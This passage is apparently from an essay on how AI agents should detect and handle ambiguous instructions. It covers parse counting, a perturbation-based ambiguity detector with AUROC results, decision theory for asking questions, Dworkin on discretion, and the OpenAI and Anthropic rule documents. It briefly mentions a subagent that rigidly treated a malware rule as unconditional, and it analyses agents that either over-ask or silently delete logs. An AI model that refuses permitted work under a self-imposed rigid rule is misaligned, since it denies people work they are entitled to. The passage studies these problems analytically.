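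AmbiK counts an instruction as ambiguous if the robot has several options at some step and the wrong choice "may lead to undesirable consequences", so its definition also measures something other than the number of readings. When there is a ceramic mug and a glass mug on the counter, an order to pour the coffee into a mug is ambiguous by this definition, and the robot should ask which one. The word "mug" has only one meaning here, so the order is really underspecified. Whether the robot should ask depends on how much the owner cares which mug it uses. By contrast, Ivanova and colleagues do not expect a robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, because people generally take that for granted.

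This may be the most useful kind of label for an employer, since it marks which doubts matter. Matching these labels also requires more than finding two readings in a sentence, because the robot has to predict which choices its owner would mind. A literalism mandate forbids acting on such predictions.

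## Detecting ambiguity without choosing a reading

According to premise 4 of the argument against bans, a follower can't sort instructions into clear and unclear without considering which readings a competent reader could take seriously. A test that flagged ambiguity without considering any readings would be a counterexample. Computer scientists have had such tests for programming languages since the 1960s, and in October 2026 a research group published one for questions people ask language models.

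### One line with two parse trees

Suppose a server runs this line in a simple programming language:

`if disk_full then if logs_old then delete else warn`

Programmers call this problem the "dangling else", because the line doesn't show which "if" the "else" belongs to. The choice affects what the server does:

| Situation | "else" belongs to "if logs_old" | "else" belongs to "if disk_full" |
|---|---|---|
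| Disk full, logs old | delete | delete |
| Disk full, logs recent | warn | do nothing |
| Disk not full | do nothing | warn |

The ambiguity comes from the language's grammar, meaning its rules for building commands out of smaller ones. Three rules are enough to produce it:

command → if condition then command

command → if condition then command else command

command → delete, or warn

A parse tree shows which rules produce a line and how they fit together. If the top rule builds the whole line, the "else" has to come from the smaller command inside it. If the middle rule does, the "else" belongs to the outer "if". Both trees produce the same words. *Syntactic Structure and Ambiguity of English* (1963), an early paper on parsing by computer, defines a sentence as ambiguous relative to a grammar if the grammar analyses it in more than one way.

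A program can count the parse trees for a line. *Preliminary Analysis of a Breadth-First Parsing Algorithm* (Martin, Church and Patil, 1981) describes a method that tries every way to split each stretch of words in two and records which pieces the grammar allows to combine. To get a count, the program multiplies the number of ways to parse the left piece by the number for the right piece, then adds up the results for all the splits. If the total for the whole line is two or more, the line is ambiguous. The count doesn't depend on what "delete" does or what the programmer wanted.

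It is harder to tell whether a grammar will ever produce an ambiguous line. No algorithm can decide this for every context-free grammar, the kind shown above, in which a rule applies to a phrase whatever surrounds it. The proof uses a puzzle that the logician Emil Post published in 1946. You are given a set of dominoes with a string of letters on each half, and you can use each domino as often as you like. The puzzle is whether you can lay some in a row so that the top halves spell the same thing as the bottom halves. No algorithm can solve this for every set of dominoes. For any set, you can write a grammar with two kinds of sentence. One kind gives the letters along the top of a row, followed by a list of the dominoes in it, and the other does the same for the bottom. A sentence has two parse trees exactly when the top and bottom of its row match, so an algorithm that could recognise every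 ambiguous grammar would also solve every domino puzzle.

Language designers avoid the problem by using grammars that are guaranteed to be unambiguous. Donald Knuth defined one such class, the LR(k) grammars, in 1965. With such a grammar, a program that reads a line from left to right, looking at most k symbols ahead, always has just one legal next step, so no line can have two trees. For any chosen k, a program can check whether a grammar belongs to the class.

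The LR(k) check gives some false alarms. Martin and colleagues describe a tiny grammar that makes strings of the letter a by starting with one a and repeatedly adding another at each end. The grammar is unambiguous because it can build a string such as "aaaaa" only outwards from the middle. But it fails the check for every k, since a program reading from the left can't locate the middle until it gets near the end.

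Premise 4 is therefore false for programming languages. A program can flag the dangling else without considering which tree a competent reader would prefer, because in a formal language every tree counts as a reading. Designers can also remove the ambiguity with a fixed default, as in C, where an "else" belongs to the nearest "if" that doesn't already have one. The C compiler GCC can still warn about such lines, because the programmer may have meant the other tree.

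### Hundreds of parses for an ordinary request

Nobody designed English to be easy to parse. McCallum points out in lecture slides on parsing that the grammar of a natural language isn't known in advance. A parser for English must therefore use a grammar that researchers have worked out from examples, and such grammars allow a surprisingly large number of parse trees.

Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, start with "Put the block in the box on the table". It has two parses, since the block may already be in the box, or the box may be on the table. Adding "in the kitchen" gives five parses, and a fourth phrase gives fourteen. These are Catalan numbers, which count the ways to bracket a row of items:

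Cat(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n − 1)

Here n is the number of added phrases, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For four phrases the formula gives 70 − 56 = 14, and for nine it gives 48,620 − 43,758 = 4,862. Church and Patil's parser found exactly 4,862 parses for a sentence with nine such phrases. (Their printed list of Catalan numbers contains a slip, 469 instead of 429, which doesn't affect the argument.)

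You can also get the fourteen by hand. Four phrases after "the block" make a row of five nouns, and the outermost division can fall after the first, second, third or fourth noun. Multiplying the possibilities on each side of each division and adding the products gives 1×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 5×1 = 14. Church and Patil noticed that a program could store these numbers in a table. It could then count the phrases, look up 14, and report an ambiguity without building a single tree, so it probably considers the readings as little as any detector could.

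The often-quoted figure of 455 parses for "List the sales of products produced in 1973 with the products produced in 1972" comes from the 1981 report by Martin and colleagues, not from Church and Patil's paper. Wasow repeats the figure in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, with slightly different wording. Removing "produced" from both places reduces the count to 28, because the word starts a clause that can attach in several places and a parser can mistake it for a main verb. Most readers don't notice the ambiguity. According to Niv, in *A Computational Model of Syntactic Processing*, people almost always resolve grammatical ambiguities unconsciously.

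The 455-parse sentence was the researchers' own example, but real requests can have just as many parses. Martin and colleagues also ran their parser on about 500 sentences that Ashok Malhotra had collected from businesspeople, who thought they were typing questions to a computer that understood English. Malhotra was actually answering from another room. The median sentence had four parses, and the worst had 958. A follower that sent back every sentence with more than one parse would have returned at least half of them.

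One manager asked for the difference between list price and actual costs divided by list price, for one plant over four years. Church and Patil report 322 parses for the full request. Suppose the list price is $10 and the cost is $8. If the division applies to the difference, the answer is 0.2, an ordinary profit margin. If it applies only to the costs, the answer is 9.2, which isn't useful. The count of 322 doesn't distinguish this choice, which changes the answer, from the many others that make no practical difference.

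Counting parses also misses some ambiguities. Wasow's example "Press passes must be displayed" may mean that nobody can enter without a pass, or only that people who have passes must show them. He sees no compelling reason to give the two readings different grammatical structures. Counting parses misses latent ambiguities too, such as the name Peerless, which two ships shared.

The count also depends on how the grammar is written. Martin and colleagues gave strings of nouns such as "water meter cover adjustment screw" a single flat structure so that the parser wouldn't waste time on every possible bracketing. Under that rule, "the backup server logs" would have one parse, so an agent told to delete them would get no warning that the phrase could mean either the logs of the backup server or backup copies of the server's logs.

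Martin and colleagues planned to resolve ambiguity by asking the user. They had heard of a commercial system that confused "me" with ME, the abbreviation for Maine, in "Print for me the sales of stair carpets". Their own parser would find both interpretations and ask which one the user meant. That works for two parses, but no user would read through 455. Church and Patil admit that "it isn't clear what to do with the list". Somebody has to decide which parses are worth asking about, and that still requires the judgement that premise 4 describes.

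### Edits that ignore meaning

Another kind of test uses a model's answers instead of the grammar. The model answers a question several times, often with the question reworded, and a program treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. This method ignores the hundreds of parses that never affect an answer.

The different wordings usually come from asking a language model to rephrase the question. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that this defeats the purpose. A model has to understand "When did the team win the championship?" before it can rephrase it, and it may settle on a particular team in the process. If its new wording names that team, the ambiguity is gone, so the answers will agree. This won't happen every time, since a careful writer can rephrase a sentence and keep its ambiguity, but it is a reasonable worry about a model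 that tends to settle on one reading without saying so.

Chen and colleagues replace the rephrasing with small edits that follow fixed rules. Their program has eleven types of edit. It can change "largest" to "biggest", expand "Who's" to "Who is", put "Quick question" at the front, or turn "How did it happen?" into "By what means did it happen?" The rules use only parts of speech, spelling and the pattern of the question. Synonyms come from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning.

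The model then answers the original question five times and each edited version once. For each pair of answers, another language model estimates how likely each is to imply the other. The program arranges these estimates in a matrix, normalises it, and uses its eigenvalues to compute a score that roughly counts the distinct answers. Ten answers score 1 if they all agree, 2 if they split into two groups with nothing in common, and 10 if they are all completely different.

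This version needs only the model's text, so it would work on a commercial model whose inner workings are secret. A variant, for models whose inner workings researchers can inspect, edits only the three words that most affect the answer.

The edits aren't always as harmless as Chen and colleagues intend. One of their examples turns "Who won?" into "Which person won?", which rules out a team or a country. Another produces "Who prevailed the game?", which is ungrammatical. The synonym rule takes each word in its most frequent sense, so an edit can remove a less common sense that the question depends on. The program has then picked a reading, even though neither it nor anyone else has compared that reading with another.

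### How often the detector ranks questions correctly

Chen and colleagues measure success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a detector gives two ambiguous questions scores of 3 and 1.5, and two clear ones 2 and 1. It ranks three of the four ambiguous-clear pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. Unlike precision and recall, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a question as ambiguous.

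The researchers used four sets of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. ABG-CoQA contains questions from conversations about a passage, and the AmbigQA questions came with a Wikipedia passage. AQuA and VQ-FA contain questions about pictures, so for these the researchers replaced Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with models that can process images. The table compares the two versions of the method with the best of four existing methods, one of which is to ask the model whether the question is ambiguous.

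| Model | Questions | Best existing method | Rule-based edits | Edits to key words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | ABG-CoQA | 0.543 | 0.615 | 0.629 |
| Qwen | AmbigQA | 0.525 | 0.630 | 0.530 |
| Qwen | AQuA | 0.674 | 0.755 | 0.708 |
| Qwen | VQ-FA | 0.587 | 0.563 | 0.613 |
| Llama | ABG-CoQA | 0.565 | 0.634 | 0.607 |
| Llama | AmbigQA | 0.558 | 0.501 | 0.562 |
| Llama | AQuA | 0.671 | 0.748 | 0.712 |
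| Llama | VQ-FA | 0.582 | 0.603 | 0.636 |
| Gemma | ABG-CoQA | 0.532 | 0.650 | 0.580 |
| Gemma | AmbigQA | 0.558 | 0.516 | 0.563 |
| Gemma | AQuA | 0.719 | 0.790 | 0.714 |
| Gemma | VQ-FA | 0.563 | 0.585 | 0.594 |

The new methods beat the best existing method in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and at least one version beats it in every row. The rule-based edits lose on VQ-FA with Qwen and on AmbigQA with Llama and Gemma, and the edits to key words lose narrowly on AQuA with Gemma. Chen and colleagues suggest that the long Wikipedia passages in AmbigQA give a model enough information to settle on one reading no matter how the program edits the question.

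Asking Qwen3-4B directly gave an AUROC of 0.542 on ABG-CoQA, which means about 54 pairs in 100 were ranked correctly. Even the better version of the new method raised that only to about 63. The set has only 200 questions, so an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, and this row alone would be weak evidence. The method's wins across so many rows are more convincing.

An experiment on the AQuA pictures supports the complaint about rephrasing. When a language model rephrased the questions instead, AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.637, and the answers to ambiguous questions varied even less than when the model answered the original question repeatedly. When a language model carried out the fixed rules in place of the simple program, it did worse on all four question sets tested, but by no more than 0.04.

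### What the answers disagree about

The detector with the best result in the table, Gemma on AQuA at 0.790, still makes many mistakes. At the cutoff that best separated the labelled questions, it flagged 376 of the 540 ambiguous ones and 46 of the 180 clear ones. Most of its flags were right, but three quarters of these questions were ambiguous. If only one question in five were ambiguous, and the detector flagged each kind at the same rate as before, about 60 per cent of its flags would be false alarms.

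Nearly half of the false alarms were questions about counting things in a picture. A model that is bad at counting gives different answers even when the question is clear. Almost all of the missed ambiguities depended on what a word such as "it" referred to, and in 69 of the missed questions the model gave at most two different answers across all the edits. Like the subagent that treated the malware rule as unconditional, a model can settle on one reading so firmly that changing the wording doesn't change its answer.

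Both errors come from using one model's answers in place of answers from a range of readers. The French Tribunal of Cassation could compare rulings from several courts, but Chen and colleagues' detector queries the same model each time. If that model can produce only one reading, small edits are unlikely to yield another.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that much of the disagreement has nothing to do with ambiguity. They show Qwen3-4B some of the edited questions with the answers it gave, then tell it to commit to one answer. On AmbigQA, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 12 to 27 per cent for ambiguous questions, and from 16 to 34 per cent for clear ones. Accuracy rose more on the clear questions, probably because the model had been unsure of the facts. Committing to one answer would also be the wrong response to ambiguity for an agent under a referral ban.

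### Whether comparing answers is comparing readings

Even an unreliable detector could be a counterexample to premise 4, because the premise concerns what a follower must do, not how well it does it. The program edits the question without understanding it, and the model answers each version separately. No step compares two readings to judge whether a competent reader could take both seriously.

A critic could reply that comparing answers amounts to comparing readings. Tang and colleagues give this some support by proving that, under their definitions, each correct answer to an ambiguous question matches exactly one group of clarifications, so either can represent a reading. But the proof depends on treating clarifications as equivalent whenever they lead to the same answer, and it covers only correct answers. The detector also reacts to wrong answers, as the counting questions show, and a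 program that can't distinguish a second reading from a miscount isn't comparing readings in any useful sense.

The critic has a stronger objection about where the detector's standards came from. The model has to interpret every version of the question, in the broad sense, to answer it. People decided which questions in the test sets were ambiguous, and without their labels nobody would know that a high score was related to ambiguity. A designer also has to choose the cutoff, and Chen and colleagues used the labels to choose theirs. Premise 4 is false if it means that the follower must consider the live readings every time it receives an instruction. But somebody plausibly has to consider readings at some point for the flags to mean anything.

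Chen and colleagues tested questions rather than orders, but an agent could try something similar with the logs instruction. It could make several small changes to the wording and list the files it would delete under each version before deleting anything. If some lists contained 60 logs and others 90, a simple program could find the 30 that appeared only in the longer lists. The agent could then ask, "Should I delete these 30 logs?" The employee could answer without anyone restating her instruction, whereas explaining an ambiguity usually requires putting the rival readings into words. But if the agent interpreted "older than 30 days" the same way every time, all the lists would match and it would delete the files without asking.

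## Whether a ban removes discretion, reduces it or moves it

An agent that deletes the files because its lists all match does not break a referral ban. But its behaviour determined what happened to the 30 newest logs, even though neither the agent nor the employee decided that the instruction was clear enough to act on. Whether that counts as discretion depends on how the word is defined.

### Dworkin's sergeant

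Ronald Dworkin drew the standard distinctions between kinds of discretion in "The Model of Rules" (1967), an attack on Hart's claim that judges have discretion when the rules run out. He compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only where surrounding restrictions leave room for it.

Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant needs judgement to apply the order's standard, and Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense. In his other weak sense, an official has discretion when nobody can overrule the decision, as when a baseball umpire decides whether the runner or the ball reached second base first. If the lieutenant had told the sergeant to pick any five men, the sergeant would have had discretion in the strong sense, because the order would have given him no standard to apply. People could still criticise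 him for choosing stupidly or spitefully, but they couldn't say that he had disobeyed.

A follower under a referral ban has discretion in all these senses. When the agent judges how likely it is that the employee meant all the logs, there is a right answer, but the agent may be bad at finding it. Deciding how much doubt justifies a question is more a matter of choice, because "refer doubtful instructions" sets no level of doubt. And if the agent doesn't ask, it usually has the last word, since the employee never learns that there was a question.

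Dworkin thought judges hardly ever have strong discretion, because the principles behind the law still apply when no rule settles a case. An agent could similarly work out a sensible level of doubt from what its employer cares about. But a literalism mandate forbids the agent to act on a view of what the employer wants. A strict mandate could therefore increase the agent's strong discretion.

### When a question is worth asking

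Simple decision theory gives one answer to how much doubt is enough. Let q be the probability that the leading reading is the one the author meant, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. If the follower goes ahead, it can expect to lose (1 − q) × L on average. If it asks, it loses c, assuming that the author's answer removes the doubt. So it should ask when

(1 − q) × L > c

Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the employee wants all 90 logs deleted, and that asking her would take five minutes. If it goes ahead and is wrong, it destroys the 30 newest logs. If nobody has copies, engineers would need 100 minutes to find out from other evidence why the website went down. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 100 = 10 minutes, so the agent should ask. If another server keeps copies that take 20 minutes to restore, the expected loss is 2 minutes, and the agent should go ahead.

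The words and the agent's confidence about what they mean are the same in both cases, so a follower that ignores consequences has to treat the cases alike. Going ahead both times loses 12 minutes on average and asking both times loses 10, whereas asking only about the irreplaceable logs loses 7. The formula also gives the confidence the agent needs to go ahead without asking, 1 − c/L, which is 95 per cent for the irreplaceable logs and 75 per cent for the ones with copies. On Doerfler's view that a text need only be clear enough for present purposes, the confidence a judge needs also depends on the stakes.

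A defender of literalism could reply that the mandate bars a follower only from using consequences to choose a reading, and still lets it use them to decide whether to ask. This amendment is sensible, but L measures a loss to the employee, so the agent needs some idea of what she would mind losing. If it regards old logs as clutter, it will estimate L as near zero and never ask. The amendment therefore lets the follower act on a view of what the author wants, but only at the recognition step.

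A follower can also reduce L instead of asking which reading is meant. The Model Spec of October 2025 gives the example of a user who wants old promotional emails deleted. OpenAI prefers an assistant that offers to archive them, so that the user can get them back. The logs agent could move the files to a recoverable folder, so that a wrong guess would do almost no harm. But archiving isn't deleting, so a strict literalist agent couldn't do this on its own initiative.

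### One ban, two followers

Suppose a cautious follower and a confident one are given the same 1,000 instructions, 200 of them ambiguous, and both are told to refer every doubtful instruction.

| | Cautious follower | Confident follower |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Questions about ambiguous instructions | 192 | 120 |
| Questions about clear instructions | 192 | about 13 |
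| Total questions | 384 | about 133 |
| Ambiguous instructions missed | 8 | 80 |

The ban permits both patterns, although one follower misses ten times as many ambiguities as the other. Language models have shown both tendencies in tests.

Whether an employer should prefer the cautious follower or the confident one depends on how much questions and missed ambiguities cost, which the ban doesn't specify. If each question costs $5 and each missed ambiguity costs $10 on average, the cautious follower costs $2,000 and the confident one about $1,467. If a missed ambiguity costs $30, the cautious follower costs $2,160 and the confident one about $3,067. The two cost the same when a missed ambiguity costs about $17.

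These sums count every question as equally useful, which overstates the benefit of the follower's caution. OpenAI warns that requiring confirmation for trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything. An employee who has answered 300 questions, half of them pointless, may click "yes" without reading the next one properly. In that case, asking doesn't remove the doubt, contrary to the assumption in the formula.

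### Setting the cutoff in advance

An author could rule out much of this variation by fixing the cutoff, such as by ordering the agent to ask whenever it is less than 95 per cent sure. This is a good reply to the argument that a ban only moves discretion, because the author now decides how much doubt requires a question, and the ban was meant to leave choices to the author. In Dworkin's terms, the agent had strong discretion over the level of doubt and now has only weak discretion, like the sergeant looking for experienced men.

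The follower still has to estimate q. An agent that has thought of only one reading will put q at or near 1, which satisfies any cutoff. An overconfident agent can also pass a cutoff it should fail, for example by reporting 97 per cent confidence when it is right only 80 per cent of the time. Kavanaugh complained that judges could not measure whether a statute's wording met a threshold of 80 to 20. A software developer is better placed because she can run an agent on thousands of instructions whose authors have explained what they meant, then compare its stated confidence with how often it was right. But somebody has to choose those instructions, and an agent that does well on them may do badly on the ones it gets in use.

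The person who sets the cutoff also often didn't write the instruction. The employee types the order about the logs, her company's developers write the agent's standing orders, and another company trains the model. Any of them could affect how readily the agent asks. So could the people who label training examples, who may never have heard of the company that uses the agent.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measures how much discretion such labellers have. A labeller typically sees two answers from a model and picks the better or safer one, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the one picked. The paper examines two public collections of these choices using 21 principles from a project that asked the public to help write rules for a chatbot. It uses GPT-4o to judge which answer, if either, each principle favoured. In roughly 15 to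 20 per cent of the pairs, the principles conflicted, so the labeller's choice in effect decided which of them mattered more. In the rest, either the relevant principles agreed or none of them favoured either answer.

Even where the principles agreed on an answer, the human labellers picked the other one 28.9 per cent of the time in one collection and 14.4 per cent in the second. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems harsh, because the researchers chose the 21 principles and the labellers weren't working from them. Anthropic, which produced one of the collections, had largely let its labellers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o went against the agreed principles less than 1 per cent of the time, but it had also judged which answers the principles favoured, so it was largely being compared with itself. A more reliable conclusion is that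 a developer who trains a model on these records can't tell which principle the labellers were putting first, or whether they had one in mind, because the records show only which answer they chose.

### Whether the total can shrink

A ban can change how much discretion there is, as well as who holds it. Without a ban, a follower that never asked would choose the reading in all 200 ambiguous cases, whether or not it noticed the ambiguity. Under the ban, the cautious follower leaves 192 of those choices to the author and the confident one leaves 120. But each follower must now decide in all 1,000 cases whether to ask. Most of these decisions are easy or harmless. The most important are those in which the follower should have asked and didn't, 8 for the cautious follower and 80 for the confident one.

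A mechanical default can remove more discretion. American courts have a "rule of the last antecedent", under which a limiting phrase normally applies only to the noun just before it. An agent that always followed this rule would apply "older than 30 days" to the backups and not the logs. It would have no discretion about this kind of ambiguity, and anybody who knew the rule could predict what it would do, but it would delete all 90 logs. Courts let context override the rule because applying it without exception gives bad results, and deciding when to override it takes judgement. The rule also can't resolve ambiguities that don't come from grammar, such as the name Peerless.

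Instruction writers can also reduce a follower's choices by writing better instructions or telling it how to read them. He, Nadeem and colleagues tested both methods in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and rephrased them as commands, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." They then gave language models conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and asked whether the chatbot's answer complied with a given rule.

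He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of judges who say that an answer complies, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With five judges, H is 0 when they all agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

The judges in the first experiment were five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When the judges had no guidance on how to read the rules, at least one dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. For a rule that answers must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, the judges failed to agree 94 per cent of the time. But many conversations have nothing to do with equality. It is hard to say whether a pancake recipe, for example, "recognises" a right to fair treatment, and human judges might disagree about it too.

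He and colleagues then took the five rules with the most disagreement and gave the judges one of twelve reading strategies, adapted from a book on legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One strategy, Narrow, is almost exactly a literalism mandate: the judge must apply the ordinary meaning of the words and not guess at any broader intention. Under Broad, the judge must do whatever best serves the rule's purpose, even if that means departing from the text. Under another strategy, the judge must assume that every word adds something to the meaning. The table gives the average entropy for 5,000 conversations.

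| Rule, shortened | No guidance | Narrow | Broad | Every word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Literalism (Narrow) made the judges more consistent, reducing average entropy over the five rules from 0.67 to 0.58. Broad reduced it almost as much, to 0.59, even though it lets judges consider purposes. Narrow produced clearly more agreement on the rules about human control and humanity's benefit, and Broad produced more on the other three. The judges still disagreed a good deal under both.

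"Every word counts" did best on average, at 0.52, although these rules are single sentences with few words to spare. Some of the improvement may have come from a warning that many rules have ambiguities the judges must resolve. The prompts with a strategy included this warning, but the prompt without guidance did not, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

In conversations where Narrow and Broad led a model to opposite verdicts, its verdict without guidance tended to match Broad. This varied by rule, but a developer who gives no guidance on interpretation will probably get a follower that leans towards reading rules by their purpose.

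### Agreement and what the author meant

Rewriting the rules had a much larger effect than guidance, although the two experiments aren't directly comparable. In the rewriting experiment, He and colleagues simulated twelve readers by prompting a single judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, with each of the twelve strategies. They picked the five rules on which these readers disagreed most and had a smaller model propose new wordings. In one version of the method, they repeatedly kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. In another, they trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text. On 5,000 new conversations, the best of the rewrites that reviewers found broadly faithful reduced average entropy from about 0.34 to 0.04.

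One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewrite only required them not to "promote or condone" these things. A pancake recipe plainly satisfies the new rule, but readers could disagree about whether it satisfies the old one, because it doesn't oppose torture in any ordinary sense. The rewrite removed this disagreement by dropping the duty to speak out. That is probably closer to what Anthropic wanted, since a recipe has no need to denounce slavery. But we infer this from the rule's purpose, not from the twelve readers' agreement, which would have been just as strong if Anthropic had wanted the denunciation.

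Another rewrite started from a rule that told the model to minimise long-term risks for humanity. The method that simply kept the wording with the least disagreement ended up requiring "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme" in every response. Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but this rewrite averaged −0.86 when seven people scored the rewrites from 1 (the original meaning had mostly survived) to −1 (it had changed significantly).

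He and colleagues accept that consistent judgements may not match the rulemaker's intent. Agreement is even weaker evidence of that intent when the readers resemble one another. Here one model played all twelve readers, and even the panel of five came from only three families of models. Merchants who had heard of only one ship called Peerless would all have read the contract the same way, giving an entropy of zero, even though two ships had that name. To test whether the models' verdicts match the rulemaker's intent, someone would have to ask Anthropic to rule on a sample of conversations and compare its rulings with the verdicts.

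Entropy is still worth measuring because high entropy shows that the outcome of a rule, as worded, depends on who applies it. The author can act on that without knowing which reader is right. If entropy is low, the followers will probably do the same thing, but the author still has to check whether it is what she wanted.

### Letter and spirit in OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

Neither company wants its models to interpret instructions strictly literally. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, an assistant must consider an instruction's wording together with its context and intent. If the intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. An assistant that takes actions should limit the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding, which is close to (1 − q) × L. OpenAI also tells the assistant to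 avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

The same document is much stricter about which actions are allowed. An assistant may use a user's broader goals to understand a request but may not pursue them in ways the instructions don't state or logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but can't message the colleague itself. For longer jobs, the user and the assistant agree on a "scope of autonomy" that lists permitted tools, a spending limit and a time at which the assistant must stop. The assistant must stay within that scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. A limit such as $4,000 needs much less interpretation than "don't spend too much", so OpenAI can reasonably expect the assistant to obey it literally.

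OpenAI's tests show a similar mixture. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a chatbot whose developer has ordered it to answer with a single haiku "no matter what". A user asks for three haikus to choose from, for a romantic poem. The user's purpose is obvious and harmless, and the developer might well have been happy to allow three, but only a single haiku counts as compliant. Respecting the intent of an order sometimes requires obeying it literally, and here the phrase "no matter what" is good evidence that the developer wanted to be taken literally.

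OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the Spec now groups its guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The revision also clarifies how the model should exercise judgement in unfamiliar situations while remaining under human direction, and changes the guidance on side effects. Listing intent first makes the Spec an even less likely template for a ban on interpreting.

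He and colleagues took their rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which was a list of principles. During training, the model drew one of them at random each time it compared two answers, as Buyl and colleagues point out, so the method didn't rank principles that conflicted. In its January 2026 constitution, by contrast, Anthropic explains the reasons for its guidance and generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It wants Claude to take requests neither too literally nor too loosely. Somebody who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but somebody who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed.

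When a passage in the constitution itself is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to prefer the reading that makes the document most coherent, in light of the text and Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. This is close to the constructive interpretation that Dworkin recommended for judges. It leaves little room for what Dworkin called strong discretion, because there is always some standard to apply, but it requires a great deal of judgement, which he called discretion in a weak sense.

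### Who can see the choice and correct it

Two instruction followers with equally wide discretion can pose very different risks if only one has to show how it used that discretion. The choice of a reading, or of how much doubt counts as ambiguity, can be made in several places.

| Where the choice happens | Who can see it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A judge calls a text clear in a written opinion | The parties, other judges and the public | A higher court, or the legislature for later cases |
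| An agent asks about a reading | The author | The author, before any harm |
| An agent goes ahead without asking | Often nobody, until something goes wrong | The author, if the action is reversible |
| A developer writes a cutoff into a prompt | Anyone with access to the prompt | The developer, for later instructions |
| Labellers choose between answers for training | The developer sees the choices but usually not the reasons | The developer, by training the model again |

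A referral ban clearly helps by moving some choices from the third row to the second, but the ambiguities that the agent misses still leave no trace, as with the Austrian judges who felt no doubt. A short report can help even when the agent hasn't noticed a second reading. If the agent lists the 90 logs it deleted, with their dates, the employee can see that this morning's are among them. The report comes too late to save the logs, unless the agent moved them somewhere recoverable or showed the list before deleting anything.

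Models are easier to test and correct than judges. A developer can give a model the same case a thousand times in an afternoon, changing one word each time, without the model remembering earlier versions as a judge would. The developer can then correct a fault in every copy at once. But Buyl and colleagues stress that a model can also repeat a bad choice in millions of conversations as soon as it is released, whereas courts build up precedents one case at a time and so have chances to catch a mistake before it spreads. Whether software is safer therefore depends on whether anyone runs the tests before release.

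Outsiders can run some of these tests. Guo and Wolfe released 596 test prompts covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec. Compliance among OpenAI's models ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which is a reason for some caution about its first place. The grading instructions included a short note for each prompt explaining what compliance meant. Guo and Wolfe say that the Spec should in theory be enough without these notes, but that the notes make grading more accurate. The people who wrote and checked the notes therefore settled part of the interpretation before the test began.

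The published prompts don't cover agents that take actions, which OpenAI tests internally. Such an agent can delete files if it misses an ambiguity. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence about how models behave and how companies get them to follow their published rules. A customer can read what OpenAI wants an agent to do with an unclear order but has much less evidence of what the agent will do.

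### What literalism does well

Predictability is the best argument for literalism. If a follower always applies the same published default to the same grammatical pattern, people can plan around it, even if the default is sometimes silly. Textualists similarly defend thresholds for considering outside evidence, because a judge with fewer sources has less room to pick the result she likes. The results of He and colleagues only partly support this argument, because guidance to follow purposes made the models about as consistent as guidance to follow words.

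OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a related case for writing explicit rules. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people outside the company would have no boundary to argue about, and the model would make all the decisions. Specific rules let users tell a bug from intended behaviour and force the company to make changes openly. This argument requires followers to give real weight to the words, because a published rule is of little use to a reader if the model freely departs from it, but it does not require a ban on interpreting.

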